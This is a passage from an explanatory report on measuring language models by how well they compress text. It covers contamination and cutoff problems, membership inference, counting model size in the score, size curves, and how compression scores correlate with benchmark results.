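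*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which follows models for up to a year after release. It uses the average bits per character over the six months before a model's release as a baseline and measures the change 3, 6, 9 and 12 months after release. The text comes from news sites, Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and discussion sites. Scores barely changed over time on Wikipedia but gradually got worse on BBC news. The ranking of the models shifted only slightly from one kind of text to another.

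Commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to compute a compression score, so FreshBench also tests how well models forecast events, such as which range a president's approval rating will fall in. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of the questions about the period before its release and 39% of those about July and August 2024. Some of the earlier answers may have been in its training data, so memorization may explain part of the drop.

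Tan and colleagues' Uncheatable Eval applies the same idea to ranking models instead of tracking their decline, using newly published text for each edition. The researchers discard very short or damaged samples and use MinHash to remove near copies within the collection. They also balance the languages among the non-English encyclopedia articles. The July 2026 edition has 7,000 samples.

Despite the test's name, Tan and colleagues don't claim it is immune to contamination. They can use MinHash to compare the samples with one another, but not with training data that developers keep secret, so the test relies on the samples' publication dates to guard against leaks.

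### Problems with dates

Models' training cutoffs are often uncertain. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023 without a published cutoff, so its small loss on 2023 text may mean that it had trained on some of that text. LLaMA's cutoff was about 2020, so two of the years that Li and colleagues counted as its training period came later, and its true loss was probably larger than the table shows. Zhu and colleagues use the release date as the cutoff, which is safer for excluding leaks, but some of the text they count as pre-cutoff is too recent for the model to have seen.

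A published cutoff gives only the latest date in the training data. Cheng and colleagues tested models on monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The RedPajama model had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it predicted versions from 2019 best. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. In the Japanese corpus, more than 80% of the pages collected around 2020 had a near copy in a later crawl, and the builders kept the later copy.

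The same problem affects the test text, because recently published text may have been written years earlier. Li and colleagues' Wikipedia articles grew from an average of 55,000 characters in 2017 to 61,000 in 2023, so much of the text in the 2023 versions was probably years old. Llama 2 13B compressed the 2023 versions to 6.66% of their size, but compressed the English encyclopedia articles that Tan and colleagues collected in 2026 only to 7.71%. Its results on news, where old text is less common, were closer, at 7.89% and 7.99%. The two studies used different procedures, but memorization of older articles probably helps explain the larger gap on encyclopedia text.

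A wholly new article can consist of old information. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify about 500 passages from the BBC and about 500 from Wikipedia. It labelled 91.9% of the BBC passages as being about recent events, but 97.8% of the Wikipedia passages as historical. Their example is an article on the history of India, which may be new to Wikipedia but restates facts already in a model's training data. Such an article is still a fair test of how well a model uses what it learned in training, but some of its sentences may be close to sentences in that data.

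AI-written text is a separate problem because language models tend to produce text that language models assign high probability to. Text by a chatbot should therefore take fewer bits than text by a person, even if it is completely new. Zhu and colleagues saw the bits per character for arXiv papers drop sharply around March 2024, when visits to ChatGPT were at a peak. They suggest that researchers had begun to write more like chatbots. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, and some researchers may have used a chatbot to write. If the explanation is right, a model's score on recent papers partly reflects how closely it resembles the chatbots that people use. The filters that Tan and colleagues describe remove damaged and repeated text but not AI-written text.

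The subjects of the text also change over time, which can affect how well it compresses. Li and colleagues' results for gzip give a rough check on this, because gzip has no training data and so can't become outdated. Gzip needed 2.2% more bits for the 2023 news than for earlier news, so that year's articles were probably somewhat harder to compress for reasons unrelated to any cutoff. LLaMA 7B's increase was larger, at 4.9%. Gzip compressed the 2023 code files better than earlier ones, but the models compressed them worse.

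A test on new text also favors models trained on more recent data. Lazaridou and colleagues found that models predict text less well the further it lies beyond their training period, as *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) recounts. News from July 2026 contains many names that were not in the training data of a 2023 model. The 4.9% that LLaMA 7B lost is about as large as the difference between neighboring sizes of Qwen3.5 on the news text used by Tan and colleagues. An older model could therefore rank below a newer one of equal ability merely because it is older. This matters most for news and least for mathematics papers, where the vocabulary changes slowly.

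Finally, once Tan and colleagues publish a test set, developers may train on it, either deliberately or by collecting the web pages it came from. A test set from July 2026 is therefore safer for testing a model from 2025 than one from 2027. Replacing the text solves this, but new scores can't be compared directly with old ones because the new text may be easier or harder. The evaluator then has to rerun the old models on the new text, which is possible as long as their weights remain available.

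### Private test sets

A developer that wants to compare its models over several years can use text it has never published. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI does this with a fixed sample of its own code. Nobody can have collected this text from the web, and because the sample never changes, the scores of old and new models remain comparable.

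Outsiders, however, can't check such a test. They don't know whether near copies of the text reached the training data, how much of the text is boilerplate, or whether the developer has started to train on more text of the same kind. They also can't run other companies' models on it. A company could publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to prove later that it hadn't changed the text, but this wouldn't prove that the model had never trained on it. With public tests on new text, anyone can inspect the samples and repeat the measurement, but the samples soon go out of date.

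### Detecting leaked text

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Using an unusually low compression score to do this is unreliable for single documents. Training on a text makes it easier to compress, but the effect of one exposure is small compared with the differences in how predictable texts are. For example, a simple recipe that was not in the training data may take fewer bits than a difficult essay that was.

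Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs show that a low score is weak evidence that a model trained on a document. If someone picks one document that the model trained on once and one that it didn't, the first has the lower bits per byte in 51.9% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Dividing the score by the size of the file after ordinary compression, to allow for simple texts, gives 51.7%. Scoring only the least probable tokens gives 52.7%, and the best method that uses only the model itself gives 56.6%. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, none of these methods detects more than 1.6% of the training documents.

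Many earlier studies reported better results, but they compared old documents that were in the training data with newer ones that weren't. The two groups differ in topic and style, so a program can often tell them apart without using the model. Detection has also become harder. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models train on more data with fewer passes over it, so each document leaves a weaker trace.

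Detection improves if the evaluator also has a reference model that never saw the document, because subtracting the reference model's score removes most of the effect of the document's difficulty. With the ideal reference, the control from the experiment, a document in the training data has a stronger signal than one outside it in 76.7% of cases. Even so, the method detects only 3.8% of documents in the training data when it wrongly flags 1% of those outside it. If one document in 500 were in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms. With a more realistic reference, the public version of the model from before the last stage of training, the 76.7% falls to 60.3%.

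Repeated copies are easier to find. With the ideal reference and the same rate of false alarms, the method caught 14% of scientific papers that the model had seen twice, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times. The last figures are rough because each rests on about 100 pairs. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange were also easier to find. The method caught 52% of them after one exposure when the researchers set the threshold using other posts of the same kind.

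An evaluator usually needs to know whether a whole test set leaked, which is easier to determine than whether a single document did. The small effects of a leak add up across documents, while the random differences between documents average out. Detecting the leak 80% of the time, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, took 13 matched pairs with the ideal reference and 87 with the earlier public version as the reference.

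The test works only if the two sets of text are matched. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the papers were in the training data. The model had improved on arXiv papers in general, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error. An evaluator could get matched text by collecting twice as many samples as needed, publishing a random half and keeping the rest private. If a later model does better on the published half than expected from an older model's scores, but not on the private half, the published text has probably leaked into its training data.

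## Model size and the cost of storing the model

The Hutter Prize guards against memorization by counting the size of the decompression program. Otherwise an entrant could store the whole gigabyte of Wikipedia text in the program and submit an empty compressed file. Tests of language models usually leave out the size of the program, including the model's parameters. Counting it would make the compression ratio much worse for a model with billions of parameters.

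### The two-part code

A recipient can't decode a compressed text without the model that encoded it. A two-part code therefore counts both:

total length = bits for the model + bits for the text encoded with the model

According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data minimizes the combined size of the model and the data compressed with it. Useful models lie between two extremes that the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page describes. A model that gives the actual text a probability of 1 encodes it in zero bits but has to contain the text, while a model that treats all texts as equally likely takes up almost no space but compresses nothing.

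Under the Hutter Prize rules, an entrant submits a compressor and a self-extracting archive, which is a program that writes out the full gigabyte when run. The score is the combined size of the two files. The programs can't use the internet, outside files or a graphics processor, and they get 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours on the test machine. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which uses the same gigabyte, also counts the size of the zipped decompressor in the score.

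These rules barely affect the results of conventional programs, because their decompressors are small. In the 2017 winning entry for the smaller Wikipedia file, the decompressor took up 42 kilobytes of the 15.3-megabyte total.

Language models compress text much less well when their own size is included in the compressed total. Each parameter usually takes 2 bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Suppose the model compresses text to 8% of its original size, and a conventional program compresses the same text to 20%. The model then saves 0.12 gigabytes more than the program on each gigabyte of text, so it has to compress about 133 gigabytes (16 ÷ 0.12) before the extra savings equal its own size.

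| Amount of text | Conventional program | Language model, including its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0.2 GB | 16.1 GB |
| 133 GB | 26.7 GB | 26.7 GB |
| 1,000 GB | 200 GB | 96 GB |

The same calculation can compare two language models. The Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters compresses the news articles of Tan and colleagues to 8.60% of their original size, and the one with 0.8 billion compresses them to 10.81%. The larger model takes up 16.4 gigabytes more, so the combined size of model and compressed text is smaller with it only when there are more than about 740 gigabytes of news to compress.

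### How counting the model reverses the ranking

Delétang and colleagues calculated compression rates with and without counting the model's size. They used three one-gigabyte files: the Hutter Prize's Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of ImageNet photographs, and speech from audiobooks. They tested Meta's Llama 2, three sizes of DeepMind's Chinchilla, and three tiny models they had trained on the first 100 megabytes of the Wikipedia file.

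Chinchilla and Llama 2 take text as input, so the researchers turned each byte of image or sound into a text character. ASCII has only 128 characters and a byte has 256 possible values, so they halved each value and stored the lost bit separately. That bit adds 12.5 percentage points to the compression rates for images and speech.

The first figure in the table excludes the model's size, and the second includes it at two bytes per parameter. The conventional programs are so small that their two figures are the same.

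| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Tiny model, 0.2 million | 30.9% → 30.9% | 194.0% → 194.0% | 146.6% → 146.6% |
| Tiny model, 0.8 million | 21.7% → 21.9% | 185.1% → 185.3% | 131.1% → 131.3% |
| Tiny model, 3.2 million | 17.0% → 17.7% | 215.8% → 216.5% | 228.2% → 228.9% |
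| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3% → 211.3% | 62.2% → 262.2% | 24.9% → 224.9% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2% → 1,410.2% | 54.7% → 1,454.7% | 23.6% → 1,423.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9% → 1,408.9% | 53.4% → 1,453.4% | 23.1% → 1,423.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3% → 14,008.3% | 48.0% → 14,048.0% | 21.0% → 14,021.0% |

When the model's size isn't counted, the largest Chinchilla compresses all three files best, despite being trained mainly on text. (The paper's abstract lists its rates as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which doesn't match the paper's table.) It does so even though the researchers gave the language models only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the conventional programs could use much more of the file. When gzip is also limited to 2,048-byte pieces, its rate for text worsens from 32.3% to 48.1%.

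When the model's size is added to the compressed size, the largest Chinchilla comes last on every file, with a total 140 times the size of the original. The tiny model with 3.2 million parameters is best on the Wikipedia text, and LZMA2 is best on images and speech. The tiny model has an advantage on Wikipedia because it was trained on a tenth of the test file. It is useless on the other files, and it more than doubles the size of the images because it gives high probability to Wikipedia text, which is almost always the wrong prediction.

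Compressing the parameters with ordinary tools hardly helps. When the researchers tried it on a model with 38 million parameters, gzip reduced them only to 92.2% of their size and LZMA2 to 89.1%. They also trained small models of many sizes and found that the best model size grows with the amount of text. Beyond that size, extra parameters take up more space than they save.

In a follow-up, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) looked for models small enough to beat conventional programs under the strict rule. They trained models of 0.8 to 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, then tested them on a gigabyte of each kind of data from other sources. With the parameters counted, the best model compressed audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Unlike Chinchilla, these small models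 could not beat conventional programs on kinds of data missing from their training.

### Why evaluators usually leave the model out

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues argue that the compressed size should include a pretrained model's parameters, because a recipient can't decode the text without them. This is right for someone who wants to send or archive a file. The size of the parameters matters less to someone choosing a model to use, who will have the model anyway and run it on many texts. That person needs to know how well the model predicts new text, which doesn't depend on how much text the evaluator tested.

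A score that includes the model's size depends on how much text is compressed. The 7,000 samples in Tan and colleagues' test total at most roughly 100 megabytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, so counting the parameters would rank the models almost entirely by size, smallest first. With a million times as much text, the parameters would barely affect the ranking.

If the model's size isn't counted, text that the model has memorized adds almost nothing to the compressed size. The Hutter Prize page suggests that huge networks may appear to beat the contest's records only because their training data contains the test text or something like it. Evaluators have to rely on text held out from training to prevent this.

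Even large models are small compared with their training data, though. According to *Information Capacity*, Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, or about 72 terabytes at four bytes per token. The parameters of the 72-billion-parameter version take up 144 gigabytes, 0.2% of the size of the training data. Even compressed to 7% of its original size, the training text would take up about 5 terabytes, so the model can't have memorized more than a small part of it.

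### Prequential coding

Counting 16 bits for every parameter probably overstates how much a model has learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the overstatement can be large, particularly for big models trained on little data. Prequential coding avoids this problem because the recipient trains an identical model while decoding, so the parameters don't need to be stored.

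The sender and the recipient start with the same small program, which sets up an untrained network and specifies exactly how to train it. The sender encodes the first piece of text with the untrained network. The recipient decodes it, and both train their networks on it. They now have identical, slightly better networks, which they use for the second piece, and so on to the end of the text. If p₀ is the untrained model and pᵢ is the model after training on the first i pieces, then

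prequential code length = −log₂ p₀(piece 1) − log₂ p₁(piece 2) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(piece n)

This is the sum of the losses during training, with each piece scored before the model trains on it.

Suppose a text has four pieces of 1,000 bytes each. The untrained network needs 8,000 bits for the first piece, then 5,000, 3,500 and 3,000 for the others as it learns. The total is 19,500 bits, compared with 32,000 uncompressed. If the finished network could encode each piece in 2,800 bits, it would need only 11,200 for the whole text. The extra 8,300 bits were needed because the network was still learning, and Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret this difference as the amount of information about the data in the trained parameters. On a graph of the loss during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level.

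Blier and Ollivier showed that a network with many parameters can still compress its data, given a suitable code. They measured the bits needed to send the correct labels for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to someone who already has the images. Treating the ten digits as equally likely takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with 32 bits per parameter takes more than 8.6 million bits for the parameters alone, which makes the network seem far worse than guessing. Prequential coding takes 4,100 bits with a network that labels 99.5% of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs, treating the labels as equally likely takes 166,000 bits, and prequential coding takes 45,300.

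Prequential coding also makes memorization useless, since a network that only stores past text can't predict the next piece. But it penalizes networks that predict poorly at first. On CIFAR-10, one large network predicted better than chance after 1,000 images, but took 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Blier and Ollivier reduced this penalty by switching between networks as the data accumulated.

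The method also takes a lot of computation. Finzi and colleagues use the usual estimate that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while prediction takes 2. Anyone decoding the text has to repeat the entire training run. According to the Hutter Prize page, large networks trained this way have achieved the best results on both of the prize's Wikipedia files, but they are too slow to qualify on the larger one.

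For language models, the prequential total measures the whole training run, including how quickly the model learned, rather than the finished model. An evaluator can't calculate it from downloaded parameters and would need the developer's record of the training losses. Developers also train on different texts, so their totals would not be comparable. Prequential coding is therefore better suited to comparing training methods on the same data than to ranking public models.

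### The size curve

When the parameters don't count, a developer can improve the score simply by building a larger model. Tan and colleagues estimated the usual improvement by fitting a curve to their 80 models:

compression rate (%) = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

Here P is the number of parameters in billions.

| Parameters | Rate on the curve | Improvement from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 8.53% | |
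| 2 billion | 7.95% | 0.58 points |
| 4 billion | 7.47% | 0.48 points |
| 8 billion | 7.08% | 0.39 points |
| 16 billion | 6.76% | 0.32 points |
| 32 billion | 6.50% | 0.26 points |

The curve approaches 5.328 as models grow but never reaches it. Each doubling of the parameters removes about 18% of the remaining distance, so halving the distance takes about 11 times as many parameters. The same gap in scores therefore represents a larger percentage difference in parameters between large models than between small ones. An improvement of 0.1 points is equivalent to 12% more parameters at 1 billion, but 36% more at 32 billion.

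Some of the floor must come from the entropy of the text, but the fit is a poor way to measure that entropy. The largest of the 80 models has 36 billion parameters, and the data don't show what happens far beyond that size. The floor also depends on which models the fit includes. For English fiction, it rises from 6.0% to 7.5% when the fit includes only the best models for their size. The best rate any model has achieved on fiction is 9.17%, so both floors are long extrapolations.

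Size accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression rates among the 80 models, and a model typically falls 0.29 points from the curve. Size accounts for 93.5% of the variation on biology papers but only 59.4% on non-English encyclopedia articles, where the mix of languages in the training data probably matters more.

A model below the curve compresses better than is usual for its size. The overall scores in Tan and colleagues' tables are not directly comparable with the curve, because the curve is byte-weighted and the scores are not. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has an overall score of 6.80%, which is 0.3 points below the curve, but part of that gap may come from the weighting.

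The curves for single categories avoid this problem because they require no weighting. The table compares two models with the curves for news and mathematics papers.

| Model and text | Actual rate | Rate on the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, news | 7.81% | 8.25% | −0.44 |
| Qwen3 14B, news | 8.35% | 8.16% | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 12B, mathematics | 6.35% | 6.42% | −0.07 |
| Qwen3 14B, mathematics | 5.93% | 6.35% | −0.42 |

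Models are typically 0.32 points from the curve for news and 0.43 points from the curve for mathematics. Gemma's result on news is clearly better than usual for its size, while Qwen's result on mathematics is about a typical distance from the curve. Either result could be due to a better design, more training, training text that resembles the test, or contamination, and the results don't show which. The curves will also move as developers release better models, so a model that beats its curve today may later fall behind it without changing.

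Nor does the curve show what would happen if a developer enlarged one particular model. It combines models from several years and many companies, which differ in their training data as well as their size. (Larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks, which complicates comparisons between those and compression.)

### Active parameters and computation

The number of parameters is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters in total but uses only about 3 billion for each token (the "A3B" in its name).

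Tan and colleagues measure a model's size by its total parameters, not just its active ones. On news, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reaches a compression ratio of 8.25%, which is 0.43 percentage points worse than the curve predicts for its 35 billion total parameters, but 0.74 points better than the curve predicts for its 3 billion active parameters.

Comparisons within a series suggest that neither the total nor the active parameter count reliably predicts how well a model compresses. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, has an overall rate of 6.52%, almost the same as the 6.53% of the ordinary 14.8-billion-parameter Qwen3. *Information Capacity* gives results for older models on a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. A Qwen2 model with 57 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, needed 2.67 bits per token, compared with 2.89 for an ordinary Qwen2 model with 7 billion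 parameters and 2.52 for one with 72 billion. But a Qwen1.5 model with 14.3 billion parameters, 2.7 billion of them active, needed 2.90 bits, slightly fewer than the 2.94 of an ordinary model with 14 billion.

Whether to count total or active parameters depends on the purpose. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B may be too large to load on one small graphics processor, but a company serving millions of users may find it cheaper to run than an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters.

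Neither count covers training. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, needed 3.29 bits per token after training on 0.5 trillion tokens and 2.74 after 3 trillion, a 17% reduction at the same size. The gains were large between 0.5 and 1 trillion tokens and between 2 and 2.5 trillion, but very small between 1 and 2 trillion. *Information Capacity* attributes this unevenness to differences in the quality of the training data.

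To compare how efficiently developers train, an evaluator could match models by training computation instead. Training takes an estimated 6 operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training one with 1 billion parameters on 16 trillion. The two models would still not be equally useful, because the larger one takes eight times as much computation per token to run. This comparison also requires developers to disclose how many tokens they trained on.

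### Information capacity

*Information Capacity* proposes a single score for compression and running cost together. For each token, it takes the number of bits saved by compression, adds a fixed correction, and divides by the logarithm of the computation:

information capacity = (S − B + b) ÷ log₂ N

S is the average size of the original text in bits per token, B is the average code length per token, and N is the number of arithmetic operations per token. A higher score is better. The correction b is negative and differs between test sets.

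On the mixed text, b is −24. A token of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 covers 33.80 bits of text on average, and the model encodes it in 2.87 bits using 15.4 billion operations. Its information capacity is therefore (33.80 − 2.87 − 24) ÷ 33.85, or 0.205.

The researchers chose b so that models of different sizes in a series score about the same, because larger models otherwise score steadily lower. With b, the five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters score between 0.203 and 0.207. A developer who has trained one small model can then estimate how well a larger one in the same series will compress text.

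The researchers tested 49 models on five sets of text. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both large mixture-of-experts models, came first and second on the mixed text. Rankings depended heavily on language. Llama 3 ranked third of 11 series on English documents and last on Chinese web pages. Mixture-of-experts models tended to do well because only their active parameters add much computation.

The score is seriously flawed as a measure of efficiency because it mostly reflects the tokenizer. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens increases S, and the correlation between information capacity and the amount of text per token was above 0.98. The researchers regard this as a strength, since fewer tokens mean less computation for the same text. But the formula rewards long tokens by far more than the computation they save, as two models on the mixed text show.

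| | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text per token | 32.84 bits | 34.82 bits |
| Code length per token | 2.82 bits | 3.03 bits |
| Compression rate | 8.59% | 8.69% |
| Operations per byte of text | 3.7 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Information capacity | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Llama compresses the text slightly better and uses less computation per byte, yet GLM's information capacity is 29% higher. The correction makes this mismatch worse because subtracting 24 bits from savings of about 30 leaves only 6 to 8, so a difference of one or two bits in token length is a large part of the remainder.

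Computation, by contrast, has little effect on the score because the formula uses its logarithm. Doubling the operations per token raises the denominator from about 34 to 35, which lowers the score by only 3%. Scores from different test sets aren't comparable because b ranges from −18.7 to −27. Like ordinary compression rates, the score works properly only for base models.

A plain graph of bits per byte against operations per byte would avoid the problems with the tokenizer and the correction. It would show Llama 3.1 8B using both fewer bits and fewer operations per byte than GLM-4 9B.

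## How closely compression follows benchmark scores

Most people who use a language model want it to answer questions or write programs, so a compression score is useful to them only if it helps predict those abilities. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing public models from many developers and by training series of models on the same data.

### The first comparisons

In 2024, Huang and colleagues carried out the best-known comparison, using 31 base models and 12 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into three areas and collected recent text to match each area. They tested 19 general-purpose models in all three areas, nine code models only in coding, and three mathematical models only in mathematics.

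| Area | Test text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | 98 million characters of code, mainly Python | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

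The correlations are between models' bits per character and their average scores in each area. They are negative because models that use fewer bits tend to score higher. A correlation of −1 would put every model exactly on a straight line, and the typical error is how far a model usually falls from the line. Small changes to a prompt can shift a benchmark score by about 2 points, so the line for knowledge could hardly fit better. Scores on individual benchmarks also followed compression closely, with correlations from −0.88 to −0.95.

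The strength of the correlation depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the correlation was −0.890 with compression of web pages and −0.930 with compression of textbooks. The amount of text mattered less, since the correlation for knowledge scores stopped improving at about three million characters.

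The mathematics result leaves out the three Qwen models, which scored better than expected from their compression. Huang and colleagues looked at the least probable tokens in the GSM8K and MATH problems and found that the Qwen models gave them unusually high probabilities. They concluded that Alibaba had probably trained the models on some of these problems. Such evidence is very weak for a single document but more convincing for whole benchmarks compared across many models. With the Qwen models included, the published scores give a correlation of −0.89.

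Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year from much less evidence. They measured how well five models compressed text from Wikipedia and took the models' benchmark scores from other papers. Only three of the models had scores for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and two other benchmarks covered two models each. The better compressor always scored higher, but random rankings would produce this result one time in 24. Only one comparison was between models of equal size. Mistral 7B compressed better than the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored 81.3% on HellaSwag, against 77.2%.

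### A curve instead of a straight line

Later work also found a strong relationship but questioned whether it is linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer code models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They repeated the earlier comparison on several of these models and found no clear relationship between compression and scores on Python tests.

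They suspected the scores were at fault. A base model may know how to solve a programming problem but surround its solution with other text, or write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of code. Some developers also include practice questions and answers in pretraining, which gives their models an advantage on benchmarks.

Xuyang and colleagues therefore briefly trained every model further, a step they call format annealing. They used 4,995 examples rewritten in the format of the benchmarks. The examples came from sources the models had probably already seen, so that the models would learn the format and little else. They stopped training each model once no more than 1% of its answers on one benchmark were empty. StarCoder2-3B went from 136 empty answers to one. Some models may still have learned more than others from the extra training, because the examples included solved programming problems.

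For the compression test, the researchers collected code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended. They removed near copies of older code and checked that the programs could compile. They did not use a language model to select the code, since that could have favored related models. The final set has 17 million characters in nine languages, 41% of it Python. The benchmarks covered writing, repairing and explaining code, and working out what a program does.

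The logarithm of the average score fell in a nearly straight line as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.956, so each equal reduction in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, if cutting 0.05 bits per character raises a score from 20% to 30%, cutting another 0.05 raises it to 45%. If the score itself followed a straight line, it would rise to 40%. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, which may be why the earlier study found a straight line. Neither can continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

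The typical error was 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first is an error in the logarithm of the score and the second is an error in the score itself. The curve fitted scores on single tasks, especially code repair, less well than the average score, and it fitted SQL, a database language, worse than Python. Xuyang and colleagues say the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

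### MMLU scores for 80 models

Tan and colleagues (2026) tested more models but used only one benchmark. They gave 80 base models the 14,042 MMLU questions with no worked examples, and took the most probable of the letters A to D as each model's answer. They then compared the models' accuracy with how well they compressed scientific papers and code.

The Spearman correlation was −0.884. This measure compares two rankings, so it doesn't matter whether the relationship is a line or a curve. Using all 14 categories of text gave almost the same result, −0.871.

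The 95% confidence interval for the main figure runs from −0.942 to −0.783, but it is probably too narrow. Tan and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing models at random from the 80, which treats each model as independent evidence. But 17 of the 80 belong to three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are likely to share training data and methods.

### The effect of model size

Larger models compress text better and also score higher on benchmarks. Size alone can therefore produce a strong correlation, even if compression says nothing about which of two equally large models is better. Here is an invented example:

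| Model | Parameters | Compression rate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 8.4% | 30% |
| B | 1 billion | 8.5% | 34% |
| C | 1 billion | 8.6% | 32% |
| D | 10 billion | 7.0% | 60% |
| E | 10 billion | 7.1% | 64% |
| F | 10 billion | 7.2% | 62% |

Across all six models, the correlation is −0.98. Within each size it is +0.5, and the best compressor has the lowest score. Choosing between models A, B and C by compression would therefore be worse than choosing at random.

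Training computation can have the same effect, since more training usually improves both measures. Neither is a problem for someone who only wants a rough idea of how capable a model is. But a high correlation across all sizes doesn't show that compression can tell apart models of similar size and training.

Model size could account for much of the −0.884 correlation between compression and MMLU scores. If size were the only link between the two, their correlation would be roughly the product of each one's correlation with size. Size accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression among the 80 models, a correlation of about 0.96 in magnitude. A correlation of about 0.92 between size and MMLU scores would then be enough to produce the −0.884.

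The true link between model size and MMLU score is probably looser than that. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that LLaMA 13B can beat GPT-3 on MMLU, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took more computation to train. LLaMA was trained on more text, and that text was better filtered.

A more direct check is to compare only models of similar size. The scores that Huang and colleagues published for each model give these correlations:

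| Area | All sizes | Up to 7 billion parameters | 50 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | −0.935 | −0.81 (7 models) | −0.31 (6 models) |
| Coding | −0.937 | −0.95 (11 models) | −0.59 (6 models) |
| Mathematics, without Qwen | −0.953 | −0.94 (8 models) | −0.88 (5 models) |

Among the small models, compression of code clearly reflects more than size. All but one of the 11 have between 6 and 7 billion parameters, yet their coding scores range from 8.5% to 46.6% and are closely correlated with compression. The correlation is −0.96 among the seven general-purpose models alone, so the specialised code models don't explain it. The general-purpose models may still differ in how much training they had.

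The result for knowledge is weaker. Among the small models, the correlation depends partly on Mistral 7B, which has both the best compression and the best score. Without that model, the correlation is −0.67. The six largest models all score between 61.0% and 63.2%, so benchmark noise could easily hide a real relationship. With only six models, the measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.7.

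Two models can differ widely in compression and still have nearly the same benchmark score. From the average small model to the average large one, knowledge scores rise by about 1.5 points for every 0.01 bits per character saved. Llama 2 70B needs 0.527 bits per character and Mixtral 8x7B needs 0.559. At that rate, Llama should score nearly 5 points higher, but it scores 63.1% and Mixtral scores 63.2%.

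### Models trained on the same data

Du and colleagues removed differences in training data by training more than 30 models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models also shared one tokenizer and one architecture. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and tested the three largest runs repeatedly during training.

Models with the same log-perplexity on the training text got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained for a long time and the other was large and trained briefly. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as log-perplexity fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99.

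The other four benchmarks were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of mathematical word problems). Scores on these stayed at chance until log-perplexity fell to about 2.2 nats per token, then began to rise. MMLU accuracy, for example, stayed near the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The 2.2 figure applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer.

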